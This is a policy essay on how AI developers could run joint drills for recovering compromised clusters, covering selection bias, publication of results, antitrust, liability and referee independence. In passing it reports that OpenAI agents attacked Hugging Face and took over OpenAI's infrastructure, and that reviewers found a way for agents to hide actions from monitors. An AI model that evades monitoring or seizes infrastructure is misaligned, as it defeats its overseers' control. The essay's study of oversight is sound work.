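Suppose an organiser invites six developers, three of which could restore a compromised cluster. If all six took part, the recovery rate would be 50%. But each developer has a rough idea of how prepared it is, so the three that can recover join, along with one that wrongly thinks it can, and the other two decline. The organiser then announces that three of four participants recovered, or 75%. That figure is accurate for the participants, but it overstates the sector's ability to recover, because the two that declined would have failed.

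Statisticians call this selection bias, and running the drill more carefully doesn't remove it. Publishing the list of invited developers, including those that refused, lets readers work out the limits of the sector's recovery rate. If both developers that refused would have failed, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. If both would have recovered, it is five out of six, or 83%. This range is wide, but it contains the true figure. Readers who see only "75%" can't tell that any developers are missing from the result.

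The organiser should publish the list before the drill starts. Otherwise a developer that had a bad first day could withdraw, and the organiser could treat it as never having joined. The Frontier Model Forum would be a convenient organiser, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that its members include neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up. A members-only drill could therefore report full attendance and still leave out a leading developer.

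A well-prepared developer might still refuse because it is moving data centres that month or its lawyers object, and the organiser could print the reason beside its name. Publishing refusals would still put pressure on developers to join, so the drill would be less voluntary than SIFMA's. The pressure is easier to justify in AI because one refusal among six developers removes a sixth of the invited group, while losing one firm in a hundred would barely affect SIFMA's drill.

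A developer that joins may also bias the results by offering its best-maintained cluster for the drill, so the referee should pick the cluster at random from a full list.

### What to publish

Developers will be more candid if their results stay private. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing out to competitors. A developer that expects bad publicity may lobby for easier faults, argue over the scoring or stay away. But if no results are published, customers and legislators learn only that a drill took place.

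Publishing an average is the usual compromise. It works for SIFMA because an average across a hundred firms conceals each firm's result, but an average across a handful of AI developers can't do that. If two take part and their average recovery time is 30 hours, the one that took 20 hours knows that the other took 40. With more participants, any group that shares its members' results can work out the combined result of the rest. Outsiders can also guess at individual results by comparing one year with the next. If all four participants recover in the first year, and four out of five do so after a newcomer joins, most readers will blame the newcomer, perhaps wrongly.

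| What the organiser releases | What outsiders learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rate | How the participants did as a group | May still identify a developer, and hides who needs to improve |
| Named pass or fail | Which developers recovered | Gives weak developers the most reason to decline |
| Full results to regulators only | Almost nothing, unless the regulator acts | The public has to trust the regulator |
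| Referee's signed summary | What each developer attempted, the result and the gaps in the evidence | Depends on the referee's independence and on the redaction terms |

A signed summary is the best of these for the public, and the referee could also give regulators the full report. The summary would state the result of each task, the time it took, what the referee could not examine, and whether the developer had removed anything from the text. It would leave out details of any weakness until the developer had fixed it. Named results would still deter some developers, which is another reason to publish the refusals.

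OpenAI has agreed to three different sets of terms for such reports in 2026, and they show how much the redaction rules matter:

- METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its agents from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.
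- For the separate review of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could again redact non-public information. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.
- Under the November agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

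A drill should use terms like Apollo's, so that the referee is free to say where there are gaps and readers can allow for them. Under the terms of the monitoring review, a short summary could mean either that the reviewers found little or that OpenAI cut a lot.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a recent lawsuit gives developers reason to worry about it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. He asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain kinds of safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay the same day. Six days later four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal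 agreement* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

A drill is much easier to defend under antitrust law than a slowdown, because it doesn't limit what any company sells or when. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds that US enforcers think existing law can accommodate joint testing and exchanges of threat information, while agreements on release dates or the pace of development raise greater concerns. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any AI developer with a concern. OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic,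 Google On AI Safety*.

Most antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, but saw value in guidance from the authorities. A joint recovery drill is an easier case, so it should need even less special treatment. The Chamber, a business group, chose the experts and doesn't report how many replied, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion.

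Company lawyers may still hesitate. Just Security quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that its members had to be cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a member's model. It also points out that guidance from federal agencies doesn't stop private lawsuits, and the September case is one. Mondaq adds that courts may still find such guidance persuasive.

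A bill in Congress would give firmer protection. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July with two members of the House. It would protect companies that share information or help one another with listed risks, including unauthorised access to AI systems and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The bill would probably cover a drill about runaway agents, but perhaps not one about an ordinary power failure. Just Security, whose writers disclose that their institute advised the sponsors, strongly favours the bill.

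Without waiting for Congress, organisers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it expects to challenge a proposed plan. Just Security calls this process too slow for AI security because it often takes months. That delay matters when a company needs to warn a rival about an attack, but the organisers of a yearly drill can apply months ahead.

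They should also make the drill easy to approve. Recovery times and machine counts could reveal the size of a developer's cluster or the timing of its next model, so developers should give their results to the referee rather than to one another. Smaller companies should be able to join on the same terms. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere objects to a few large companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. His objection would be strong if those companies set a standard that only they could afford to meet.

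### Liability and reporting duties

A drill leaves a record of what a developer knew. Suppose a developer fails the restoration task in March because of a weakness in its standard template and does not fix it. In September, a real intruder uses the weakness to steal customers' data. The customers' lawyers will want the referee's report because it shows the company had six months' warning. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and antitrust law, is already investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel testimony and documents, and reports that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI.

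A developer that declines the drill still has any weakness the drill would have exposed, and is less likely to find it before an intruder does. If it takes part, fails and promptly repairs the fault, the record should usually help its legal defence. A record of failing and then doing nothing for six months would hurt it most, and a company that does this deserves little sympathy. Congress could still encourage candour by keeping drill results out of civil lawsuits if the developer repairs the fault by a deadline.

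The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives developers only weak legal protection for reporting a failed recovery. It protects companies that share signs of an attack or ways to defend against it, and a report on a failed recovery may be neither. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The House has passed a ten-year extension as part of its annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not agreed to it when the coalition wrote in November.

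The Frontier Model Forum has a related worry that companies will rationally share less if joining an information-sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report to government. A joint drill can largely avoid this if simulated break-ins don't count as incidents and so go unreported, while the usual reporting duties apply to any real intruder the drill uncovers. Exempting real incidents would go too far, because a developer could then use a drill to hide one. The rule should add little burden for developers in California, where most incidents become reportable only if somebody suffers serious harm.

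### Who pays the referee, and who sets the limits?

The review of the Hugging Face incident is the best available evidence of how an outside referee might do. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research contributed to METR's report, which is unusually open about the limits on their work.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It depended more on OpenAI's goodwill. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It was also aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and the disclosure counts in its favour. Still, a referee that needs to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it never takes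 a fee.

The developers in a joint drill could pay equal shares into a fund, and a separate body could appoint the referee for several years. A developer that disliked its score could then leave the drill but couldn't choose another referee.

OpenAI also set the review's scope, which covered events only up to 13 July and left out the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans for repairs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told reporters that the review covered "only a small part" of events and arguably not the most important part, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. These limits may have been reasonable for a study of how agents behave, but in a recovery drill they would leave the referee with almost nothing to score, because recovery happens after the break-in.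 The referee therefore has to set the scope, and should publish it before the drill.

The team's conclusions changed as OpenAI gave it more time and more transcripts. OpenAI first invited the team for two days, then asked it back twice, for a total of six. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it received 1,196 from a broader search, including some it already had. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the team's view changed "in big ways" during the review, and that it understood some of the main ideas only on the last day. If the review had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received a less accurate account, even if both sides had been honest.

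The reviewers had so much to read that they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR noticed no lies in its output but couldn't rule them out. A drill referee would have less to read, because its own team stages the break-in and knows what it planted. The referee should still avoid relying on a participant's model to judge that participant.

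OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the reviewers back, sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and making staff available during a busy period. In the earlier monitoring review, the reviewers also had access to internal code and documents, and they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since patched the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers did not verify this. A drill referee has to verify repairs because they are part of what the drill measures.

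Companies reasonably worry that outside evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. In the monitoring review, OpenAI addressed this by escorting the evaluators and lending them devices that never left the building. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, argues that the makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also have intellectual property to protect and still give outsiders access. Apollo's November agreement goes further than the summer reviews, with a team of six for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that even this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

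#### Staff who talk to the referee

A referee also needs employees who can speak freely. METR's team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had put together the datasets, and found their openness helpful. In a drill, staff could tell the referee which machines are missing from the official list or which step of the recovery plan nobody has tried. But they may say little if they fear their employer will punish them for revealing too much, and the employer has real secrets to protect.

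Written rules would protect both sides. Before the drill, each developer could name the staff who may speak to the referee, list the few subjects that are off limits, and promise not to punish anyone who follows these rules. The referee should be able to meet those staff without a manager present. Apollo's terms leave a gap here, because it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

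### Voluntary or compulsory drills

A voluntary drill could start soon, and developers have recently promised to accept an outside check similar to the one it would use. According to Baker Botts, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a meeting on 29 September. The accord commits them to use third-party auditors and to have an independent board committee review the audit reports. But it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". A developer that did badly in a voluntary drill could skip the next one and suffer only embarrassment.

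Making the drills compulsory would remove the selection problem, because all six developers in the example would have to take part and the organiser would report 50%. It would also let someone other than the developers choose the referee. But companies might do only what the rule demands, as a broker in finance can by completing two trades, and a bad minimum would be harder to correct once it was in law.

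In *AI Integrity* (June 2026), Banerjee and Aarne propose a gradual move from voluntary to mandatory participation. The US government would organise red-team exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into developers' infrastructure and specialist companies try to corrupt the developers' models. One or two developers would volunteer in the first year, and two or three more would join in the second. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers that have federal contracts above a certain value or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

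The gradual start is sensible, because the pilots would reveal bad rules before anyone had to follow them. But at most five developers, all volunteers, would have taken part by the end of the second year, so their results would be better evidence about the method than about the sector. Under the third-year rule, a developer without large federal contracts could still stay out unless the government designated it.

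These exercises would test whether attackers can get in and tamper with a model, so the organisers would have to add recovery tasks. Some of the design would carry over well. Banerjee and Aarne would use dedicated test systems for the attacks on models, accepting some loss of realism. The attackers would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages in later rounds. A recovery drill could use the same sequence to find out how severe a break-in each developer can recover from.

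The government would classify the results and share anonymized lessons among the participants. The proposal's reason is that published results could help attackers plan. Technical details could do that, but a statement that a developer restored its cluster in 19 hours and kept the attackers out would help them much less. If the results are classified, a customer would learn no more from a compulsory exercise than from a confidential voluntary one.

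A government referee would solve some of the problems that METR had, since developers wouldn't choose it or set its dates. But intelligence agencies would get a close look at private companies' systems, and the government is a large customer that may want a particular model back in service quickly. An independent referee with a legal right of access would avoid most of these problems.

The best rule would probably make participation and honest reporting compulsory, but not success at the first attempt. The NRC similarly gives nuclear operators room to correct mistakes they find themselves. A developer would face a penalty for skipping the drill, misleading the referee or leaving a known fault unrepaired. Illinois may be a place to start, because it will require annual independent compliance audits of AI developers from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. If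 the state also required a drill, the same auditors could check that each developer had held it and repaired the faults it revealed.
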